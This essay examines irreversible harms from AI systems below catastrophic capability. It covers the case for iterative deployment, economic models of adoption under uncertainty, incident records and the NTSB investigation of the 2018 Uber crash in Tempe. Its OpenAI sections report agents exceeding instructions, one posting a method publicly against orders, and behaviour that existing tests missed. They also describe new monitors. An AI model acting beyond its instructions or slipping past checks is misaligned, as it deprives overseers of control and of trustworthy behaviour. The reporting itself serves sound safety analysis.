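# Irreversible harms from AI systems too weak to cause catastrophe

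## Learning from early failures and the meaning of irreversible

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps and using what goes wrong with each one to improve the next. Some AI developers defend it as the safer way to build powerful AI. They argue that nobody can predict everything people will do with a new system, and that a system with modest abilities does modest damage while its developers find out. But some of that damage remains after the developers fix the system. For example, nobody can revive a person killed in a crash or recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied. Products already in use raise the questions of how much irreversible harm early systems cause and whether it weakens the case for releasing them.

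These systems are weak only in that they cannot cause a catastrophe. They may still drive a car, write working software or hold a conversation for hours.

### The case for releasing early

The reasoning is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement by the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ability. On that view today's systems are mainly good for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Spelled out,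 the argument runs like this:

1. Present systems have limited abilities, so their failures do limited damage.
2. Society survives that damage and can still correct its course.
3. Developers see the failures in real use, including some that no laboratory test would have turned up, and repair them.
4. The next system is a little stronger. Its developers start from the earlier repairs, and the public has had time to adapt.
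5. Powerful systems therefore end up safer than they would if developers built them in private and released them all at once.

The argument's conclusion is about later systems, and its steps require only that society can absorb the harm from early failures, not that anyone undo it. Economists have built formal models of a similar choice, between learning by doing (finding out about a technology's harms by using it) and learning by waiting (finding out through research and the passage of time, without wider use).

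Learning from early failures depends largely on continuous progress. If abilities jumped between releases, lessons from the weaker system might not apply to the stronger one. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits, which it might test in secure settings or offer only to trusted users. It describes possible harms ranging from those that affect one person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It uses "irrecoverable" only for the far end of that range, so the range has no separate place for harms that are small but irrecoverable.

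OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the strategy in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He put more emphasis on how society learns, writing that people need time to contend with each level of capability, understand it and integrate it. He added that OpenAI does not intend this to be its only safety strategy, that it has a duty to minimise local harms as well as catastrophic ones, and that it will "learn quickly and course-correct".

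In 2019 OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for fear of malicious use. Its 2025 statement attributes that decision to the older, discontinuous view of AI progress, and Altman now calls the worry misplaced. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage argues that OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, which was already iterative, and that many safety experts welcomed the caution given what people knew then. The dispute bears on irreversibility because a developer cannot take back a model's files after publishing them, and a staged release lets it learn more while it can still change its decision.

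### A repair reported in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a worked example of this method. It describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes pursued its goals in ways its users had not allowed, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of one action at a time. It also gave users better ways to inspect the work.

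Before restoring access, OpenAI staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is good evidence that real use turns up failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence of how well the repair worked. OpenAI gives no catch rate and notes that the model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay. Conditions were also favourable, since access was limited, somebody was watching, and the model ran where OpenAI could switch it off.

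In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second such halt in three months. The first came after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again. Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly say that the method worked, since the company noticed the problem and stopped, but the second halt also shows that fixing one failure may not prevent the next.

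By the end of November, OpenAI wanted more than learning from use. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check. These thresholds guard against loss of control over very powerful AI but do little about harms from systems far below them.

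### Three ways a harm can outlast its fix

A *fix* is any change that stops a system from causing the same harm again, such as an update, a recall or a withdrawal. *Sub-catastrophic harm* is harm that leaves society able to go on and correct its course, however grave it is for those affected. People often call such harm "recoverable", which can be true for society but not for the victims, who may have died.

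*Permanent loss* is harm that no later act can undo, such as death. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that driver-assistance software has led to numerous accidents, some of them fatal. A manufacturer can correct the software in every car it has sold, which protects future drivers but cannot bring back the people who died.

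An *unrecallable copy* is a file, technique or record that has spread beyond the control of whoever released it. A footnote in OpenAI's July report describes an example. The internal model had found a better way to train a small language model, the task in a public contest, and posted the method publicly despite instructions to share it only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by a different AI model that another company was evaluating. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from this, but a dangerous method could spread the same way, and closing the post quickly would do as little to stop it.

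*Entrenchment*, or lock-in, is the slowest of these processes. People could in principle reverse an entrenched arrangement, but reversing it becomes harder as they come to depend on it. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, the technology has usually become part of the economy and daily life, and change has become slow and expensive.

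One of Hoffmann's cases that fits the description well is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker stresses that the score should inform doctors' decisions, not determine them. But many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled substances, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences rely heavily on the score, and some patients in chronic pain struggle to get their medicine. Engineers could improve the scoring with an update, but undoing the arrangement around it would require new laws in many states and then a change in doctors' habits.

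### Weights, copies and control

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on who holds its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A *hosted model* runs only on its provider's computers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model at any time. This kind of control let OpenAI pause access to its long-running model.

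An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Such models help researchers and businesses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risks as spreading "irreversibly once weights are released". Its priorities include testing, before release, what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm.

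The usual way to retrain a model is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. A law firm might fine-tune a model to handle contracts better, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities. It requires a large number of the original's answers, but no access to its weights. A provider that hosts a model therefore controls that model, but does not have the same control over abilities that others have already copied from it. If the provider withdraws the original, the distilled model keeps running.

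### Four questions to put to any harm

Four questions separate the cases better than the bare word "irreversible" does.

- Can anyone stop the cause?
- Can anyone restore the loss?
- Does the harm keep growing after the fix?
- What would reversal cost?

If an update fixes the fault behind a fatal crash, deaths from that fault stop once every car has the update, but no amount of money can bring back the people already killed. Published weights are different because copies remain after the developer takes down the original download, and new users can keep fine-tuning them for purposes nobody had in mind at release. Reversing the release would mean finding every copy. In the NarxCare case, reversal is possible, and the argument would be about how much it would cost.

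The case for learning from failures depends most on whether the harm keeps growing after the fix. If it stops, someone can at least add up the harm and weigh it against the lesson. If it keeps growing, nobody knows the total at the time of release, and it may still be rising long after the lesson is out of date.

### What incident records show about weak systems

Incident records allow a partial check of the claim that limited abilities mean limited damage. Hoffmann used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. She derived six mechanisms by which AI causes harm from an earlier CSET project that had classified over 200 of these cases, then tested the scheme on a new random sample of 200. Errors, malfunctions and biased outputs played a part in 89 of the sampled cases, more than any other mechanism.

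Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm to date "correlates only weakly" with what a model can do. It depends more on the context in which people use a system and how they govern it. Two of the cases show why. A testing company used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sat an English test on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years the software flagged an implausible 97% of the recordings. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of those in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

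Neither program was close to the frontier of AI. They caused harm because institutions treated their outputs as authoritative. The Arkansas case is also evidence against the assumption that developers notice failures in use and fix them, because the people affected had been complaining all along.

Hoffmann gives no coefficient for the correlation; "weakly" is a judgement from reading cases, many of which involve single-purpose tools. The database depends on journalists, so it over-represents whatever catches their attention, and it misses harms that build up without a distinct incident. It also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per use. The review, from October 2025, predates the 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents, in which greater ability and persistence seem to have been a large part of the problem. The review supports the modest claim that low capability has not kept harm low,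 but it does not show that capability is harmless.

### A threshold for prevention

If some harms persist after every fix, regulators need a way to tell in advance which ones require more than repair. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes the "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" for this purpose. The paper compares four sets of rules and guidance, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. It finds that they work well for harms that authorities can detect, attribute and largely repair, but lack an explicit point at which prevention must supplement repair.

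Duseja sets that point by defining "effectively irreversible harm" as harm that leaves no practicable way back to "functional equivalence", a state that works as well as the one before, within the time spans that matter to policymakers. The response then depends on the harm:

- For harm that someone can restore, ordinary remedies are enough.
- Irreversible harm that stays local calls for strict liability, under which the responsible company pays whether or not it was careless.
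- Irreversible harm that spreads through society calls for precautions in the design of the system, such as human oversight that investigators can trace and records of where a piece of content came from.
- Job losses from automation that works as intended go to economic policy.

The definition is broader than permanent loss, since it can include an entrenched arrangement that would take decades to undo. That seems right for policy, but someone has to judge what counts as equivalent and how long is too long. They have to do this before release, when, by Collingridge's argument, they know least. A fatal crash would presumably fall under strict liability. Its survivors would receive money, and manufacturers would have a reason to take more care, but no special precaution would apply before the cars went on sale.

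Much therefore depends on how well anyone can measure these harms, and the available evidence varies a great deal from one to another.

| Harm | Kind of irreversibility | Evidence available | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in automated driving | Permanent loss | Crash investigations | Detailed on causes, but few cases |
| Deaths after conversations with chatbots | Permanent loss | Court filings, company data | Many claims are allegations that no court has tested |
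| Public copies of model weights | Unrecallable copy | Counts on sharing platforms | Private copies go uncounted |
| Spread of AI techniques | Unrecallable copy | Time lags between first use and reuse | Others may have found the technique independently |
| Personal data absorbed by models | Unrecallable copy | Laboratory experiments on removal | Results may not carry over to products in use |
| AI-generated text on the web | Unrecallable copy | Simulations, measurements of web pages | Results depend on assumptions and imperfect detectors |
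| Damage to public trust | Possibly entrenchment | Surveys, experiments | Short-term answers may not reflect lasting change |
| Early industry practices that become standard | Entrenchment | Institutional histories | No way to rerun events without the early choice |
| Laws and corporate power | Entrenchment | Settlements, lobbying records | Spending does not prove influence |
| State surveillance | Entrenchment | Official data, histories | Agencies disclose only part of what they do |

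## Economic models of deploying in order to learn

Advocates of iterative deployment accept early harm in exchange for information. Economists have studied when such a trade is worthwhile since the 1970s, starting with decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if people expect to know more later. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*.

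Suppose a government must decide whether to clear a forest for farmland. Farming the land will be worth 100 in the future. The forest will be worth 200 if biologists find valuable species in it and 20 if they don't. The odds are even, so the forest will be worth 110 on average. If the government had to make a permanent choice today, it would keep the forest and expect 110. If it can wait for the biologists' findings, it will keep the forest if it is worth 200 and farm the land for 100 otherwise, which averages 150. The extra 40 is the quasi-option value, which the government would lose by clearing the forest today.

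Quasi-option value is what people expect to get by choosing after new information arrives, minus what they expect from the best choice they could make before it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that it is never negative, roughly because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information. The result doesn't depend on people disliking risk, and the same mathematics describes a company that can put off building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

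An irreversible action can still be worth taking. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher, who write that the effect of irreversibility is to "reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against ...". Clearing the forest at once would be right if the early harvests were worth over 50 more than what the standing forest provides in the meantime.

Other economists had objected that sometimes the only way to learn is to start. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that this strengthens the case for some development, and gave the example of exploratory drilling off California, which lets an oil company find out whether there is oil. But researchers can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning without development was often the more relevant kind, and said that only evidence could show which kind mattered in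 a given case. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. Economists now have much the same disagreement about AI, and call the two kinds of learning "learning by waiting" and "learning by doing".

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have widely harmful uses. They call this a "disaster", a term that covers disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks as well as worse harms. After a disaster, sectors that use the new technology try to go back to the old one, but some can't. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harm learning.

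A single "planner", a hypothetical decision-maker who weighs everybody's gains and losses, chooses when each sector should switch. The planner learns only from how much time passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, however few sectors have switched. Each year without one therefore slightly lowers the planner's estimate of the probability of disaster. A planner who starts at 20% is at about 8% after 20 such years.

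Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (D − N) ÷ (ρ − gₙ) ]

where:

- N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology.
- D is the yearly damage from the sector's use of the new technology after a disaster.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if so.
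- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The bracket on the right is the loss from getting stuck, which is all the output the old technology would have produced plus all the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ minus a growth rate is the standard way to add up yearly amounts that grow forever.

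The expected loss is proportional to the probability η, so halving η halves the loss. Suppose a disaster would do damage equal to three times a sector's output, and 30 years have passed without one. The paper's other numbers are a 4% discount rate, growth of 2.6% for the new technology and 2% for the old, and an η of 50%. The new technology then produces about 20% more than the old. The chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck is about 0.13%, but a stuck sector would lose about 221 years of the old technology's current output. The expected loss is therefore 29% of a year's output, more than the 20% gain, so the sector should wait. If η were 25%, the expected loss would be 15%, and the sector should adopt the new technology.

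At η = 0 the right side is zero, and the planner adopts the new technology as soon as it is more productive. This result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a sector able to switch back does so at the moment of disaster, before it suffers any damage. The model therefore covers only harm that continues because nobody can stop it, and leaves out deaths that occur before a company withdraws its product.

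The model's most surprising result is that, when damages are large, sufficiently fast growth in a technology calls for slower adoption. Damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so its present value rises as ρ − gₙ shrinks, that is, as growth approaches the discount rate. At 2.6% growth, each unit of lasting yearly damage counts as 71 units today; at 3.8% it counts as 500. A short delay also forgoes little, since most of the benefit from a fast-growing technology lies far in the future. In the paper's example, full adoption should take about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%.

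Those durations are illustrations, not forecasts. The jump to 60 years is largely due to a growth rate just below the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the figure of 500 would fall to 83. Faster growth can also have the opposite effect. Early on, it may speed adoption because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, and in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, it calls for faster adoption throughout.

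Acemoglu and Lensman then replace the planner with private companies, which count only the damage that falls on them. These companies adopt the technology too early, and sometimes sectors adopt it in the wrong order. A social media platform, for example, might profit from disinformation that hurts everyone else. A tax on use could correct this, and it should be highest where switching back is least likely and where the gap between social and private damage is widest. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can still help by barring use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

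### Learning by doing

A planner learns little by waiting if harm appears only when the technology is used. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, keeps the planner and the concern that adoption may be hard to reverse, but makes learning depend on use. The model has two periods. In the first, the planner decides what share of possible uses to allow, from none to all. Each unit of use brings a benefit and, with some probability, damage larger than the benefit. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period equals the share of uses allowed, so allowing half gives a 50% chance of discovery and allowing all makes it certain.

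Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the probability of harm is 0.3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The expected net benefit of using the technology is then 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per period, so it is only just worth having.

Suppose first that the planner allows all use at once and can stop it after discovering harm. If the technology is safe, society gains 1 now and 0.9 later. If it is harmful, society loses 2 now (damage of 3 less the benefit of 1), and the planner then stops all use. The expected value is 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.73. If the planner cannot stop use, society loses another 1.8 in the second period when the technology is harmful, and the expected value falls to 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.3 × 3.8 = 0.19.

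For a first-period share x, the value is 0.09 + 0.64x if adoption is reversible and 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x² if it is not. The 0.09 is the value of allowing nothing at first and then, having learned nothing, allowing everything. The 0.64 is the sum of 0.1, the average gain from first-period use, and 0.54, the value of finding out. The −0.54x² term appears because discovery helps only with uses that have not started, while the share x already in place continues to do damage. When adoption is irreversible, the best share is 0.64 ÷ 1.08, or about 59%, which gives a value of 0.28.

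| Share of uses allowed in the first period | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting with perfect research, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 59% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The last column applies Gans's version of learning by waiting, in which researchers find any harm during the first period whether or not anyone uses the technology. The technology and its risk are the same in all three columns, but the best choice changes from allowing everything to allowing 59% to allowing nothing. Even if researchers had only a 35% chance of finding the harm, allowing nothing in the first period would be worth 0.28, as much as the best experiment on the public.

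Irreversibility also lowers the probability of harm at which the planner should stop allowing full adoption. Let b be the benefit, d the damage, μ the probability of harm and δ the weight of 0.9 on the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. This is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb), which is 1.9 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.49. Without learning, the limit would be 0.33, so a planner who expects to lose in the first period may still go ahead to gain information. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only up to b ÷ (d + δ(d − b)), or about 0.21. Above that, the best share falls gradually to about 41% as the probability rises to 0.37, and then drops to zero.

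Gans's January 2024 draft prints the reversible limit with d − δb in the denominator instead of d + δb, which would make the limit 0.90. This must be wrong, because the draft's own payoff expression gives a large loss from full adoption at those odds. The draft also misprints the formula for the best irreversible share, which as printed gives 77%. These errors do not affect the qualitative argument, and Gans (2025), the journal version under the same title, keeps the conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, more so when adoption is reversible.

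Gans doubts that laboratories can find the harms that matter most here. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the summary of his argument in Economic Policy, challenges advocates of delay by saying that a pause is worthwhile if people can learn about the harms during it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, also notes that early adoption, especially if selective, may help people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman list this among the questions they leave open.

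But even if learning requires use, it may not require much. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption, and much of the case for large releases depends on that assumption. If a trial covering 5% of uses would instead reveal any harm, the trial would be worth 0.61 even with irreversible adoption, more than twice the 0.28 from the best share in the table. Fisher and Hanemann asked how much development the information takes, and for AI the answer probably differs by harm. A modest trial might expose a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it would provide little evidence about what happens to public trust when half the population uses one.

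In a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans favors running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, and finding ways to make adoption easier to reverse. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy from a model in which developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their expectations. The regulator first decides whether a system can be released directly or must be tested in a restricted setting called a sandbox. After the test, it either approves the system for public release or requires the developer to withdraw it. Taxes on harm alone do not achieve the best outcome in their model, because a developer who wrongly believes a system is safe expects to pay little.

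### Limiting the speed

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. As for real regulators, information arrives both as use grows and as time passes. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for years. Real companies know more than their regulators, and in the model the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm may also suffer less than society does if things go wrong, or gain more if they go right.

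Their proposal is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator revises at each date as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything, but it cannot pay to exceed the cap. For example, a regulator might let 10% of hospitals use a diagnostic system in the first year. If the year goes well, the cap rises to 30%. If there are reports of missed tumours, the cap stays at 10%, because deployment cannot be reduced in the model.

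Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem concerns a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Under any policy, some combination of these two unknowns is worst for society, and the speed limit makes that worst outcome as good as any policy can, including taxes. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than running the firm directly, and the speed limit gives the same result if the firm goes right up to it. If the firm stays below the limit, it must have seen something discouraging or want to keep the scale low in case bad news arrives. Since the firm is keener to expand than society is, a reason strong enough to hold it back would hold society back too. Society therefore does at least as well as under direct control.

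The second theorem covers regulators who may later change their policy. A policy is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot find a replacement that does at least as well in every case and better in some. When there are finitely many levels of the technology, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm knows and wants. The speed limit works even if nobody can bind future regulators, whereas under other policies a firm might hold back or rush ahead to influence the next set of rules.

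The guarantee covers only what society can expect given the regulator's information. A regulator with poor information will set a poor cap, and harm can still occur below a good one. Someone also has to measure the scale and enforce the limit, which is feasible for a hosted model but hardly feasible for one whose weights are public. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

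A slower pace gives people time to make a technology safer, as well as to learn whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe at some rate as people work on it. Nobody knows what that rate is for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) focuses on this problem in a model of catastrophic loss of control. In the model, a short delay greatly reduces risk if safety research is productive, but the same reduction can take years if it is not. In Gan's main scenario, which is based on one forecasting group's judgements, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to get below a monthly ceiling on risk. Weak systems cause far less serious harms, but the case for waiting until those harms can be fixed also depends on the unknown rate of safety progress.

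### Noticing the harm

In Gans's model, full adoption always exposes harm before the second period. Real institutions detect harm less reliably. Arkansas's home-care algorithm was in full use, but it took a lawsuit to expose the error.

In the example, if full adoption exposed harm only half the time, its value when reversible would fall from 0.73 to 0.46, and the highest acceptable probability of harm would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40. At a 45% probability of harm, a planner who wrongly assumed that harm was certain to be discovered would expect a gain of about 0.15 from full adoption, when the true expectation would be a loss of 0.26. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would make a similar mistake if harm had already begun without anyone recognising it, because each year without recognised harm would lower the planner's estimate of the danger.

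The argument for learning by doing therefore depends on complaint lines, incident reports and investigators who follow them up, as well as on use. A company that releases a product widely without these takes on the risk but gets only part of the information.

### What counts as irreversible

None of the models explains why adoption might be impossible to reverse. Gans treats it as either fully reversible or completely irreversible, Acemoglu and Lensman assign a fixed probability that it can't be reversed, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume its scale can never fall. If we combine the first two approaches by giving Gans's planner some chance of being unable to stop after discovering harm, full adoption remains best in the numerical example until that chance reaches almost 60%. This implies that a moderate risk of being unable to stop is tolerable, but only with the example's odds and perfect discovery.

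The chance is probably not fixed, since dependence tends to grow as more people adopt a technology. Developers can also lower the chance by hosting a model instead of publishing its weights, so how they release a system may matter as much as when they release it.

The models also use "irreversible" more narrowly than most people would. Gans's reversible case still includes all the damage of the first period, so if that damage consists of deaths, "reversible" means only that there will be no more of them. A copy that can't be recalled or an entrenched practice fits the irreversible case much better, because the harm can continue after everyone has recognised it. Both Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damage from benefits in a single total, so enough extra output can outweigh any number of deaths, regardless of who receives the output and who dies. A planner might accept that sum, but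 the models don't address the objection a family might raise if it never agreed to be part of the experiment.

Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered but waiting lets irreversible warming continue. If a medical AI system would save lives, the deaths that occur while regulators study it are as irreversible as those a bad system would cause. The models include the benefits that society misses by waiting, but treat them, like the damage, as lost output.

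### More than one decision-maker

Acemoglu and Lensman's model with companies and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model with a firm relax the assumption of a single planner, but both still assume one regulator with authority over the technology. One objection, raised on Marginal Revolution, is that rival nations exist, possibly with worse values. If a rival will release the same technology anyway, a country that holds back gets less protection than the models suggest and may lose influence.

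The objection is serious, but it can also favour waiting, because a rival's deployment produces information too, and a country that holds back can learn from another's accidents without suffering them. When copies and techniques cross borders, however, the cautious country may suffer the harm as well as learn from it. Gan models rivalry as a simple deadline, after which further delay would give the rival the lead, and cites other models in which the rival acts strategically.

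### Numbers that nobody has measured

The models show that the decision to deploy depends on how likely harm is, how large it would be, how much use it takes to reveal it, whether anyone would notice, and whether they could then stop, but these facts have to come from elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman got their starting probability of 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. They set the chance of getting stuck at 50% without citing evidence. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values on which the best path depends.

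Environmental economists have had half a century to estimate quasi-option value, but the OECD found only a handful of attempts. One of them, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified more conservation. But this effect was considerably less important than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. If AI is similar, a good estimate of the damage would improve decisions more than a better theory of waiting.

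Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. This is a claim about what has happened since 2023, and their theorems do not depend on it.

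## Crash investigations of automated driving deaths

Cars that partly or wholly drive themselves have killed people. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has investigated some of these deaths in great detail. Its investigators collect the data the car recorded, interview witnesses and inspect the road. The board then publishes a *probable cause* and any contributing factors. By contrast, much of the evidence on deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits, which begin with one side's account.

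The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. The board criticises regulators as well as companies, but it can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, sets and enforces vehicle safety standards.

### Tempe: a fault repaired after one death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the car's data for the seconds before the crash.

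| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
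| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Employee takes the wheel |

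The sensors detected the woman in good time, but whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was steadily crossing the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely within Uber's limits on braking, not if it could only make the impact less severe. Based on the police estimate of how quickly the car could slow on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. About 22 metres remained when the delay began. If the car had braked then, it might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to act, but probably at a much lower speed.

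Uber's system also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while it was driving the car. That left emergency braking to the employee, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

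Uber's testing had exposed most of these dangers before anyone died, but the company's precautions had become weaker. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked the recordings from inside the cars. Midway through that period, it stopped sending a second employee in each car.

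Uber suspended road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor soon had the state withdraw the company's permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, two employees rode in each car, and a chime sounded if a camera detected that the employee at the wheel had looked away for several seconds.

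Uber also replayed the crash in a simulation, where the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This suggests that the fix worked for this fault. It is weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers knew which scene they were preparing it for. By then, Uber was testing on real roads only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

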